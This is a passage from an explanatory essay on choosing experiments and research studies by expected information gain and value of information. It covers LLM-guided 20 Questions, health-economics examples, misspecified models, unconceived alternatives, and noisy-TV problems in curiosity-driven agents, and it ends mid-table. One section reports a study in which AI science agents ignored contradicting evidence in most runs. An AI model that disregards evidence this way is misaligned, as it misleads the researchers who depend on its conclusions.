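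Suppose the target is a celebrity. The questioning model proposes a varied set of people the target might be. The software discards anyone who conflicts with the answers so far and gives the rest equal probability. The model then suggests several questions. For each question and each remaining person, it estimates how likely each answer would be. The software uses these estimates to score each question by its expected information gain, then asks the one with the highest score.

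Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a game in which the target is already known to be a man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Giving the model the man's name would reduce that to 0.17, so the question scores 0.80. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as unpredictable, at 0.89 bits, but giving the model his name would barely reduce the entropy, so the question scores 0.01.

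In tests with six language models and three sets of 100 targets, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply telling the model to ask an informative question, and never lowered it. The table gives the percentage of games that GPT-4o won, with several variations on the method.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
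| Told to ask an informative question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Picked from the candidate questions by its own judgement | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Score used only the entropy of the answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Full score, but without filtering the model's beliefs | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Full BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Good candidate questions helped, but the model chose among them less well than the formula did. Leaving out the noise term also hurt performance a lot, especially in games about celebrities. Choudhury and colleagues found that the models put far too much confidence in a few possibilities, and that even GPT-4o often suggested targets that earlier answers had ruled out. When the formula used these beliefs without filtering them, GPT-4o won fewer games about animals and things than it did with no formula at all.

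GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may ask better questions unaided. Still, these results are a reason not to treat a chatbot's list of its own uncertainties as if it came from this kind of calculation. The calculation needs sensible probabilities, and the researchers had to correct GPT-4o's before the calculation was useful.

The gains were smaller when the model had to learn someone's taste in films. It could ask each of 200 simulated users five questions before recommending ten films, and BED-LLM's recommendations earned somewhat higher ratings than those of the other methods. A person's taste is harder to identify precisely than the name of an animal, and telling the model to ask informative questions already worked fairly well. Scientific questions also vary in how precisely they can be answered, and the method should do best where the rival explanations are distinct and predict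 clearly different results.

In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to experiments. Their program writes each hypothesis in English and as computer code, so that it can check the hypothesis against the evidence. A language model proposes the hypotheses and a handful of experiments, and the program selects the experiment with the highest expected information gain.

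Researchers tested the program on Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. The program was meant to imitate human learners, and it predicted people's answers better than a language model alone or a Bayesian program designed for the task. A shopping-assistant version chose more informative questions than language models that were only prompted.

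In both projects, the formula can only rank experiments that the language model proposes, so the decisive experiment can't be selected if the model leaves it out. Scientists could add their own candidates, and the software could score those the same way.

### What an answer is worth

In 20 Questions, every question uses one turn and the only aim is to name the target. A funder also has to consider whether knowing the answer would change what anyone does. Lindley deliberately left decisions out of his measure because it was for experiments meant to "gain knowledge about the world". Value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a result before deciding. Glynn, Gc and colleagues recount in *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence* that Raiffa and Schlaifer developed it to help businesses maximise profit, and health economists later adapted it to maximise health.

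A hypothetical new treatment has a 20% chance of being better than the existing one by 10 units of health per patient, and an 80% chance of being worse by 5. On average it is 2 units worse (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2), so without more evidence doctors should keep using the existing treatment. A perfect study would let them switch only if the new treatment is better, so the study is worth an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units per patient. It also resolves 0.72 bits of uncertainty.

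Another study would test which of two chemical pathways the existing treatment works through. The two pathways are equally likely, so a perfect study would provide one full bit of information. It would be worth nothing to patients, because doctors would prescribe the treatment in the same way whatever the answer. Expected information gain still ranks this study above the one of the new treatment.

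The two measures can conflict even for studies of the same question. Economists call the 2 units the expected value of perfect information. The value of a real study, which can be wrong, is its expected value of sample information. A study of the new treatment that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time would be worth 1.4 units per patient. One that was wrong 40% of the time would still provide about 0.02 bits of information but would be worth nothing, because even after a favourable result the new treatment would look worse on average than the old one, and nobody would switch.

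Value of information also has a weakness, because somebody has to specify the decision in advance. Knowing the chemical pathway might lead to a better drug in ten years, and the study scores zero only because nobody included that possibility in the calculation. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (Woods, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) presents a version meant for studies that inform near-term choices about health programmes. For basic research, where no one can list the decisions that might follow, information gain may well be the better guide, provided people have already judged the question worth asking.

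### How health economists rank studies

Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, complain that experts and other interested parties mostly set research priorities by consensus, a process that tends to lack transparency and that special interests can influence. Calculating the value of each proposed study is meant to be more objective, and it can give surprising results. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, which advises on running clinical trials, considers whether to telephone people to remind them about joining a trial. The evidence suggests that reminders multiply recruitment by a factor of 1.25 to 3.02. The range is wide, but reminders help even at the bottom of it, so the guidance puts the value of further research at zero.

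Woods and colleagues analysed a harder case, a programme of HIV self-testing in Malawi. They measured its effects in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count healthy years lost to illness or early death, and assumed that $500 spent elsewhere could avert one DALY. On the available evidence, the programme would avert about 108,000 more DALYs than the same money would elsewhere, so it was worth starting. But it would cost $471 per DALY averted, only slightly less than the $500 assumed for other spending.

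Two proposed studies could have changed that verdict. One would measure the programme's cost per person, and the other would measure the share of people who would receive a diagnosis. Each had a one-in-three chance of showing that the programme was not worth its cost. But the cost study could avert up to 89,000 DALYs, compared with 42,000 for the diagnosis study, because a mistake about cost would do more harm on average.

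The gap widened once Woods and colleagues accounted for how long each study would take, which was one year for the cost study and three for the study of diagnoses. If the programme ran in the meantime, the figures fell to about 66,000 for the cost study and 12,000 for the study of diagnoses. Delaying the programme until the study of diagnoses was finished would be about 20,000 DALYs worse than doing no research, because people would go without self-testing for three years.

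All of this depends on the $500 figure. Woods and colleagues also tried $138, an estimate for health spending in Malawi generally, and both studies lost their value. At $138, the programme would be a poor use of money even on optimistic assumptions, so no study result could justify it. The ranking of studies about HIV tests therefore depends partly on what else Malawi's health system could do with the money, which neither study would measure.

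Full economic models take a long time to build, so Glynn and colleagues designed a quicker method for funders and applicants. It needs nine inputs, including the number of patients affected each year, the cost and length of the study, and how long its findings will stay useful. The health agency could not get most of these from its model's uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment, so people would have to supply them or other models would have to estimate them.

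The example is a trial of patient-directed early exercise after surgery for torn shoulder tendons. A pilot study had found that early exercise reduced pain and disability by 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, but left a 22% chance that it was worse than standard care. About 9,000 people a year have the operation. By averaging over the chance and size of a mistake, Glynn and colleagues estimated that choosing a treatment on current evidence, rather than knowing which was better, would add about 8,600 points of pain and disability a year across all these patients.

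They then assumed that the findings would matter for 20 years, subtracted the four and a half years that the trial would take, and gave less weight to later benefits. On these assumptions, the trial could save about 88,000 points for £1.8 million, or £21 a point. They estimated that this was equivalent to roughly £4,500 for each additional year of healthy life. The applicants included the analysis in their successful bid to Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research.

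Glynn and colleagues assumed the 20-year horizon because they had no evidence about how quickly shoulder rehabilitation changes. By a rough calculation, a 10-year horizon would remove more than half of the benefit. They also calculated the value of perfect information, which assumes the trial would leave no doubt about which treatment was better, so the 88,000 points are an upper limit. Using perfect information in this way seems to be common, since *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a systematic review, found no study in its field that had calculated the value of a specific research design.

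Researchers have typically used these methods to supplement the standard calculation of how many patients a trial needs, according to *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*. Caution is sensible, because applicants who fill in the numbers themselves have a reason to choose generous ones. But a reviewer who doubts the 20 years can change it to ten and see how the result changes. It is much harder to test a committee's hunch or a language model's preference this way.

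## Questions the model cannot represent

A reviewer can question the 20-year horizon in the shoulder trial because it appears in the calculation, but an explanation the model leaves out does not appear anywhere. Expected information gain averages over the explanations in the hypothesis space and treats all others as impossible, so an experiment does not score higher for being able to reveal one of them. MacKay warned of this weakness in 1992, in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*.

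Any wrong model will make poor use of data. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the danger is greater when the model also chooses the data, because its uncertainty covers only which of its explanations is right, not the possibility that all of them are wrong. They warn that a system that updates after each result can occasionally get stuck on nearly identical experiments and produce a poor dataset. Their extreme example is a straight line, which is simple enough to work through in full.

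### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a quantity y depends on a setting x, which can take any value from −1 to 1. The model assumes a straight line,

y = a + bx + noise,

and starts with independent normal priors (bell curves) for a, the height of the line at the centre, and b, its slope. If the noise is also normal, the expected information gain from one reading at x is

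EIG(x) = ½ log₂(1 + v(x)/σ²).

Here v(x) is the variance, or squared spread, of the model's current estimate of the line's height at x, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The best place to measure is therefore where this estimate is most uncertain. At the start, v(x) is the variance of a plus x² times the variance of b, which is largest at x = −1 and x = 1. Later readings change v(x), but it always curves upwards, so its highest point is still at x = −1 or x = 1. Rainforth and colleagues note that this holds for any prior.

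If the true relationship is a straight line, measuring at the ends is efficient because two points far apart determine a line more precisely than two close together. Suppose instead that the true relationship is y = x² and, for simplicity, that every reading is exact. At both ends x² equals 1, so every reading is 1, and the model fits a flat line at y = 1.

The model also becomes very confident. Suppose its priors are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and it assumes measurement errors of about 0.1. After ten readings at each end, it estimates the height at the centre as 1.00, give or take 0.02. The true height there is 0, so a single reading at the centre would expose the mistake. But that reading scores only 0.035 bits, while another reading at either end scores 0.069, so the software chooses an end again. Checking the model against the 20 existing readings would not reveal the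 mistake either, because they fit the flat line perfectly.

If every point between −1 and 1 matters equally, the model's mean squared error is the average of (1 − x²)², which is 8/15, or about 0.53. The best straight line is flat at a height of 1/3, the average value of x², and its error is 4/45, or about 0.09. A researcher who took readings at random, evenly across the range, would approach that line as the readings accumulated. The model fitted to the carefully chosen data has six times that line's error.

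Data chosen using a limited model can still cause problems after researchers stop using that model. Rainforth and colleagues point out that people often reuse data for purposes other than the original one, and that the way the data were chosen affects later attempts to check or compare models. A colleague who later suspected a curve could not use the 20 readings to test for one, because x² and the flat line pass through exactly the same measured points.

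Choosing measurements to improve predictions instead of parameter estimates doesn't fix this. Suppose the researcher uses EPIG, the score that Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed, with the whole range from −1 to 1 as the target population. After the first few readings, the ends would still score highest, because measuring there is the best way to improve predictions everywhere if the relationship really is a straight line. The researcher specifies which predictions matter, but the software still uses the straight-line model to work out which data would improve them.

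### Where the error comes from

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error of a wrong model into three parts. Let f\* be the truth, f̄ the best approximation to it in the hypothesis space, and f̂ what the model actually learned. The average, E, is over the cases that matter to the user:

E[(f̂ − f\*)²] = E[(f̄ − f\*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)]

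The first part is the misspecification error, which would remain even if the model learned the best approximation available to it. The second is the estimation error, the distance between what the model learned and that best approximation. The third is the interaction between these two errors, which adds to the total if they tend to point the same way and reduces it if they tend to cancel.

In the example, the flat line at 1 is 2/3 above the best line at 1/3, so the estimation error is (2/3)² = 4/9. The best line is too high near the centre and too low near the ends, and these errors average to zero, so the interaction is zero.

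| Part of the error | Readings at the ends | Many readings spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | 4/45 | 4/45 |
| Estimation | 4/9 | close to 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8/15 | close to 4/45 |

The straight-line assumption therefore causes only a sixth of the error. The rest comes from the measurement points the model selected. Estimation error usually shrinks as data accumulate, but here it would stay at 4/9 even after a million readings.

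Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error, building on earlier work by other researchers. It has the form

error ≤ C × (B² + sampling term ± interaction term),

where B is the largest gap between the truth and the best approximation, and the sampling term shrinks as the number of readings grows. C measures how unrepresentative the data are. It is the largest ratio, at any x, between how common that x is among the cases that matter and how common it is in the data. If one reading in ten came from an even spread across the range and the rest came from the ends, every interior point would be ten times as common among the cases that matter as in the data, so C would be 10. If all the readings came from the ends, C would be infinite. Tang and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that every possible experiment has some chance of being chosen.

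C multiplies B², so unrepresentative data can magnify the harm from a wrong model. Collecting more of the same data does not reduce C. But the formula gives only a limit, and Tang and colleagues say nobody has yet established how close real errors come to it.

Choosing data by information gain does not always backfire when the model is wrong. Sollich and Saad's 1990s paper *Learning from queries for maximum information gain in imperfectly learnable problems* analysed a very simple neural network (the student) that learned from the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher computed a weighted total of its inputs and output only the total's sign. The student could output only a weighted total, so it could approximate the teacher but never match it.

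Sollich and Saad compared two ways of choosing which inputs to try. Inputs that most reduced uncertainty about the teacher gave worse results than random ones, even with unlimited data. They clustered ever closer to the boundary where the teacher's output changes sign, so the student learned too steep a response. Inputs that most reduced uncertainty about the student's own parameters gave better results than random ones, although the advantage faded as the data grew. Each new input lay in the direction that earlier ones had explored least, and because all possible inputs lay on a sphere, the choices could not get stuck at the extremes of a range.

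A more accurate model can choose worse data for a simpler model to learn from. A health agency could have this problem if it used a detailed disease simulation to select studies and then used the results to fit a short risk score that doctors fill in on paper.

### Repairs and what they assume

Researchers have proposed several ways to choose experiments using a model that may be wrong. Tang and colleagues' method, R-IDeA, multiplies each candidate's expected information gain by two other factors. The first is higher if adding the candidate would make the data more like the cases that matter. The second is higher where the current fit is far from an estimate of the best fit, which comes from a second model trained to match the data so far while differing from the first.

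Tang and colleagues tested R-IDeA by fitting a straight line to a gentle curve, locating the sources of a signal from its strength at different points, and choosing when to take blood samples after a dose of a drug. It made smaller errors than random choice or ordinary information gain in all three tests. In the last two, its data were the least representative of any method's, so being representative cannot explain its success there. Tang and colleagues attribute R-IDeA's success to errors that cancel. That can't be the whole explanation for the straight-line test, where the interaction over the cases that matter is zero whichever line the model learns. The improvement there must have come from a smaller estimation error.

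Both R-IDeA and EPIG require someone to specify the cases that matter, but R-IDeA compares those cases with the data directly, without using the straight-line model to estimate which data would help. In the x² example, giving that comparison enough weight would move some readings from the ends toward the middle.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) take a different approach in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replacing the standard Bayesian update with a more flexible rule. In its main version, readings far from the model's prediction count for less, both in learning from results and in scoring the next experiment. They tested it on data with outliers, such as a faulty instrument might produce, and on data whose noise differed from what the model assumed. It usually beat the standard method on data with outliers, but in a test on drug concentrations it did worse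 when the model was right, because it learned more slowly.

Both faults concern the noise rather than the shape of the relationship. In Barlas and colleagues' straight-line test, most methods still measured at the extremes. Discounting surprises could even make the x² problem worse. Suppose a technician took one reading at the centre anyway and got 0, where the model had predicted 1 with a spread of about 0.1. One of the weighting rules that Barlas and colleagues tried would treat this reading, the most useful in the dataset, as faulty and give it roughly a hundredth of the weight of a reading that matched the prediction.

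They also ran R-IDeA on their drug-concentration problem. When the model was wrong, R-IDeA did so much worse than the other methods that they left it off the main chart, although it had come first in Tang and colleagues' drug test. The two teams measured error differently, so their results may not conflict directly, but the results suggest that each method protects mainly against the kinds of mistake its designers had in mind.

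In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) instead plan for the worst case. They treat design as a game in which the experimenter picks an experiment, and an imaginary opponent then picks the version of reality that makes it least informative, within a set statistical distance of the model. The experimenter has to fix that distance in advance, which they call a subjective choice, much like choosing a prior. If the distance is too large, the opponent can make every experiment worthless.

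One test simulated a comparison of two options, A and B, on 100 people whose responses varied more than the model assumed. The best robust setting reduced the typical error in the estimated response rates by a third, from 0.106 to 0.071, but it did so by assigning all 100 people to the same option. That may be a sensible way to keep the average error down, but it presumably doesn't help anyone who wants to know which option is better. In a second test, on a straight line with more extreme noise than the model assumed, the robust method reduced the error by only about 4%.

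This method also fails on the x² example. For a straight line with normal noise, its score is ½ log₂(1 + αv(x)/σ²), where α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the experimenter trusts the model less. Changing α changes the scores but not their order, so the method still measures only at the ends.

Researchers could look for questions the current model cannot represent by comparing it with a named alternative. In *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, Catanach and Das (2023) propose one score for how well an experiment could tell the two models apart, and another for how much an experimenter with the wrong model would learn, as judged by the right one. The second score can be negative, meaning the experiment would leave the experimenter further from the truth. Since the right model is usually unknown, they suggest supplying a set of plausible alternatives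 or testing small departures from the current model.

Suppose that after the 20 readings in the example, the researcher gives the curve y = x² a probability of 1%. A reading at the centre would settle whether the line or the curve was right, which adds 0.08 bits to that reading's score. The centre now scores about 0.12 bits, against 0.07 at the ends, so the software chooses it. Ordinary information gain therefore works even if the right alternative has only a small probability, as long as somebody has thought of it.

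### Theories nobody has thought of

Scientists often defend a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the theories they have considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history that it often wasn't, because able scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported about as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists came to accept. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

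In one of Stanford's cases, Darwin explained inheritance by proposing that every part of the body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material. A system that ranked experiments by information gain over the hypotheses Darwin considered would have recommended studying how the particles travel. Francis Galton did roughly that in 1871 by transfusing blood between rabbits of different breeds. The blood had no effect on the colour of their offspring, and Darwin replied that he had never said the particles travelled in blood.

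Stanford's argument is mainly about fundamental theories. It has less force against ordinary applied research, such as studies of telephone reminders, where a revolution in understanding is unlikely. But the drug example shows that the result of a routine trial can also have an explanation nobody had considered, in that case a common blood-pressure pill.

An obvious remedy is to add a hypothesis that means "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all. In the drug example, the model's two hypotheses were recovery rates of 60% and 30%, and 80 of 200 patients recovered. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 10% and the other two have 45% each. To update these probabilities, the software needs a figure for how likely 80 recoveries would be if neither hypothesis were right, but "neither" doesn't imply one.

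The researcher has to make up the catch-all's predictions. If it treats every count from 0 to 200 as equally likely, its probability rises from 10% to 64% after the trial. That result is much better than near-certainty in a false explanation, but it depends heavily on arbitrary choices. With a prior of 1%, the catch-all reaches only 14%. With the 10% prior and a catch-all limited to recovery rates between 30% and 60%, it reaches 85%.

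The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that the problem has no solution, because estimating how probable a result is under theories nobody has thought of would require predicting the future of science. He proposed comparing only the theories scientists already have. This comparison can identify which of those theories is best supported, but it can't be used to score experiments by how well they could show that all of them are wrong.

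A catch-all also gives little guidance on what to study next. In this version it means "some other recovery rate", so the software would recommend counting more recoveries. A larger trial would establish that the rate is about 40%, but the software would still not raise the blood-pressure pill as a possibility. The catch-all is useful as a warning if somebody then looks for the cause.

### Questions with no place in the data

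Sometimes people know about an alternative, but the data have no field for it, as with damp housing in the health agency's records. People who never reach a hospital, perhaps because the nearest one is too far away, have no records at all. The model could predict outcomes for every recorded patient with great confidence and still be badly wrong about people without records.

The scientific literature has similar gaps. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that published papers leave out much of what laboratories know. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without writing it down, and often couldn't write it down. For example, researchers learn which published recipes need adjusting, which chemicals vary between suppliers, and what a measurement looks like when something has gone wrong. Most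 failed experiments also go unpublished.

The main example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. Several groups may have tried a family of materials and dropped it without publishing their negative results. A model trained on papers could then be uncertain about that family and recommend testing it, even though those groups already know it fails. A funder that followed that recommendation would pay to repeat the failed experiments.

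People can fill some of these gaps by writing more down. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and others, who trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make chemical compounds. The conditions it selected for new compounds worked better than those chosen by experienced chemists. Tacit skill is harder to record. Bisht and colleagues suggest videos of laboratory work with comments from experienced researchers, but acknowledge that these would be expensive and hard to standardise.

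### Whether language models escape the problem

Language models have a real advantage over the simple models that make up most of this section, because their hypothesis space includes, in a sense, anything that people can describe in words. If asked why only 40% of patients recovered, a current language model would very probably mention interactions with other drugs. The hard part of the x² example was thinking that the straight line might be a curve, and a language model would certainly suggest that within seconds.

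Still, a model may not propose a hypothesis that it could express. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 language models from four companies the full text of about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. By a measure that counts near-duplicates as one idea, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about three. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised the figure only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology. The experiment compared models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether ten scientists would have done better. It does show that the hypotheses a model proposes can cover a much narrower range than those it could express.

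Bisht and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. Published papers mostly reflect a field's consensus, and later training towards answers that human raters prefer may narrow the range further. They admit that their experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

Another reply is that failed predictions will eventually expose a wrong model, but this works only if the research collects data that contradict the model. The drug trial happened to collect data that contradict both explanations. If the 30% explanation were right, about 60 of the 200 patients should recover, and 80 or more would recover in fewer than one trial in 500. A statistician who checked the favoured explanation against the data, instead of only against its rival, would notice that something was wrong. In the x² example, the software never collects contradicting data, so no prediction fails.

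Even when researchers notice a failure, they may explain it with the hypotheses they already have. By the 1840s, astronomers had known for years that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Some inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, one of those who had predicted Neptune, reported that Mercury was also straying slightly from its predicted orbit and proposed another unseen planet. Astronomers spent decades searching for this planet, which did not exist. In 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the discrepancy. A machine that ranked possible observations in 1860 could also reasonably have favored searching for the proposed planet.

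Bisht and colleagues give the later example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern with five-fold symmetry in a crystal, which was impossible under the accepted theory of crystals. Other scientists were hostile for years, but Shechtman was right and won a Nobel Prize in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern. They may be right, but much of the profession discarded it too, and it was still pursued because one person kept insisting on it. There is less room for that kind of persistence when many laboratories share a single model.

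The evidence on how AI agents handle failed predictions is mixed. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ríos-García and others of more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs, and revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in only 26% of cases. The choice of underlying model explained 41.4% of the variation in success, compared with 1.5% for the software built around it, so better models may well behave differently. The heating experiment that Clark describes suggests that they do, since the two strongest models worked reliably even when the simulator left out real physics and nobody told them.

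That experiment gave quick and fairly clear feedback, since the agents could compare the simulator with real measurements. Medical studies seldom offer that.

A language model may be most useful to the health agency for suggesting what the agency's records leave out. Given the trial report, it could suggest that another drug was interfering and recommend recording what else each patient takes. The agency's own model could not have suggested this, and it still cannot estimate the benefit of recording that information, because it has no data on other drugs. Somebody would have to decide to pay for collecting the data before any calculation could show that they were worth having.

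## When a measure of uncertainty becomes a target

Even if the agency did pay for those data, and its model could represent every question that mattered, ranking studies by the model's uncertainty would still be risky because money would depend on that measure. A measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. This is the usual modern form of Goodhart's law, which goes back to a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about British monetary policy in 1975. Exam results, for example, are a fair guide to how well a school teaches, but a worse one if the school's budget depends on them.

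The agency uses uncertainty as a proxy for what is worth finding out. This can fail in four ways, most of which don't require anyone to cheat. Noise can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. The highest scores on a list tend to be overestimates. Mistakes that a model makes confidently do not show up as gaps. Anyone paid to reduce measured uncertainty benefits from exaggerating it beforehand.

### Noise that looks like ignorance

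The simplest measure of what a model doesn't know is how badly it predicts. The game-playing programs that Krenn and Champion describe are rewarded for predicting badly, and researchers call them "curious". In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested such agents in video games and simulated mazes. In about three-quarters of 48 Atari games, the better of two versions scored more points than an agent that acted at random. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because game designers lead players towards new things as they progress. Nobody has designed the natural world this way, so surprising results in science may not be useful.

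They then put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so changing the channel always earned a reward. With the television there, agents took far longer to learn to reach the goal, although some eventually reached it consistently. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It can occur without true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or missing observations can have the same effect.

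For the health agency, the equivalent of the television might be an unreliable blood test or a badly worded questionnaire. Either would keep attracting studies because the model could never predict its results. Expected information gain is supposed to prevent this by subtracting the noise, but doing so requires a good estimate of the noise.

According to Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, most research on language models measures only their total uncertainty and does not separate out the part that more information would remove. A funder that ranked questions by a chatbot's total uncertainty would therefore risk paying for research that can't reduce it. Some of the uncertainty may come from the wording of the question. A model may be unsure whether a drug "works" because the question doesn't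 say for whom or compared with what, and the funder could fix that by rewriting the question instead of funding a trial.

### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

One repair is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, start from a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

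Bias is how far the model's predictions are from the truth on average, over all the datasets it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one dataset to another. A curious agent should look for high variance, because variance is the part of its error that more experience can reduce, but it observes only its total error, which also includes bias and noise. One such agent therefore predicts how large its error will be from noise alone and earns a reward only for error beyond that. In simulated rooms with a noisy television, it explored widely, while an agent rewarded for its whole error hardly explored.

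In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another fix, which is to reward the agent for learning progress, meaning any improvement in its predictions, however bad they still are. Since no agent can get better at predicting random pictures, it should soon stop earning rewards for watching the television.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several rewards on a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, so a model can learn it. In the other half, the pattern is random at every visit. After each agent had taken 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured its model's prediction error on the learnable half. The table gives the average error over five runs, so lower is better.

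| What the agent earned a reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells it had seldom visited | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Error beyond a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error beyond the true noise | 1.74 |

A model that predicted mid-gray for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agents that sought out prediction error learned almost nothing about the learnable half.

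More surprisingly, rewarding one step of improvement did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang blame the method's estimate of the noise, which comes from a single observation and is poor until the model is nearly trained. Training on one random picture also makes the model slightly better at predicting that picture, which counts as progress even though it doesn't help with the next one. The result is not conclusive, since the five runs of each method overlap and moving at random works well in an open grid, but it shows that a reward designed to ignore noise can still fail to do better than random movement.

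The best realistic method trains a second network to learn how hard each cell is to predict. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) also use a second network, which estimates how large the model's error was before its latest update. They prove that without this kind of averaging, an agent can receive a negative reward for data that taught it something. They tested their method on a standard problem in which an agent drives a car in a valley, and measured the share of possible positions and speeds that it explored. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and produced random readings.

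| Reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error, counting only what the agent can affect | 91% | 13% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise (Mavor-Parker and colleagues) | 33% | 13% |

Of the methods Hou and colleagues tested, learning progress performed best under noise, but three others beat it by more than ten points without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version could be luck, since there were only five runs. Subtracting the predicted noise did badly in both versions, although it had worked in its inventors' own tests.

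All these results come from games and simulations. The idea that a research funder would behave like an agent in front of a television is an inference from them, and the repairs may not transfer well. Bhaskara and Wang's best agent needed about 400 steps to learn how noisy the random cells were. At four studies a year, the health agency would need a century to complete 400, though it could learn faster from repeated measurements within each study.

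The repairs also don't help with questions the model cannot represent. Bhaskara and Wang note that their noise estimate includes any error the model cannot reduce. They consider this efficient, because an agent shouldn't spend time on what it cannot learn. It is less useful to a funder, because studying something like the unrecorded blood-pressure pill would appear to offer almost no reward.

### Why the top of the list is overrated

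Even when scores are right on average, the winning proposal's score will usually be too high. Suppose a funder scores 100 equally good proposals, and each score includes an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that all 100 errors are below z is Φ(z)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(z) is the chance that one error is below z. This is one half when z is about 2.46, so the top score is likely to be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, even though nobody has exaggerated anything.

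The expected error in the top score is 1.5 standard deviations with ten proposals and 3.2 with 1,000. AI systems can write proposals very cheaply, so funders may well choose from longer lists and be more disappointed by the winners.

Real proposals do differ in quality. If their true quality varies as much as the errors in their scores, the best of 100 scores will be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, but only half of that lead will reflect true quality. The funder should still pick that proposal, since on average it is 1.8 standard deviations better than a random choice. But the funder would be mistaken to expect the full 3.5 and, for instance, cancel a reliable programme to pay for the proposal.

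Unequal errors do more damage because they change which proposal wins. Suppose that all 100 proposals are equally good, but the errors are twice as large for 50 of them. By a rough calculation, one of those 50 will get the top score about 99% of the time. A model's errors are probably largest on subjects where it has little data, so these subjects could dominate the top of the list just because the model scores them less accurately. If the funder knows how large the errors are, it can correct for them by pulling the less reliable scores further towards the average.

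These are calculations, not observations of any funder, and they apply to a committee's scores as much as to a model's.

### Testing again or trying something new

A funder or laboratory can also measure the leading candidates again, but each repeat uses money that could have paid for something new. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) built a simulation called Wellocate to measure how well language models make this trade-off.

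A model has to find a good protein variant among 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters. It gets 15 rounds of four tests, or 60 in all. Only 7% of the candidates work. If the model orders a test of any other candidate, the simulation rejects the order and the model has to choose a replacement. It loses the test if three replacements in a row are also rejected. About 15% of valid tests fail by chance. The rest return the candidate's true value plus an error of about 7%, a figure taken from a real laboratory method. At the end, the model names one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value. The best possible score is 8.76.

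Karim and Keon ran five models on an artificial set of values and on real measurements of two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ, with the letters scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. The models had no tools and worked only from the record of earlier rounds. Karim and Keon compared them with a simple scripted rule, which re-tested its best candidate a fixed number of times each round and used its other tests on new candidates that differed from it by one letter.

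| | Repeat tests, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Repeat tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
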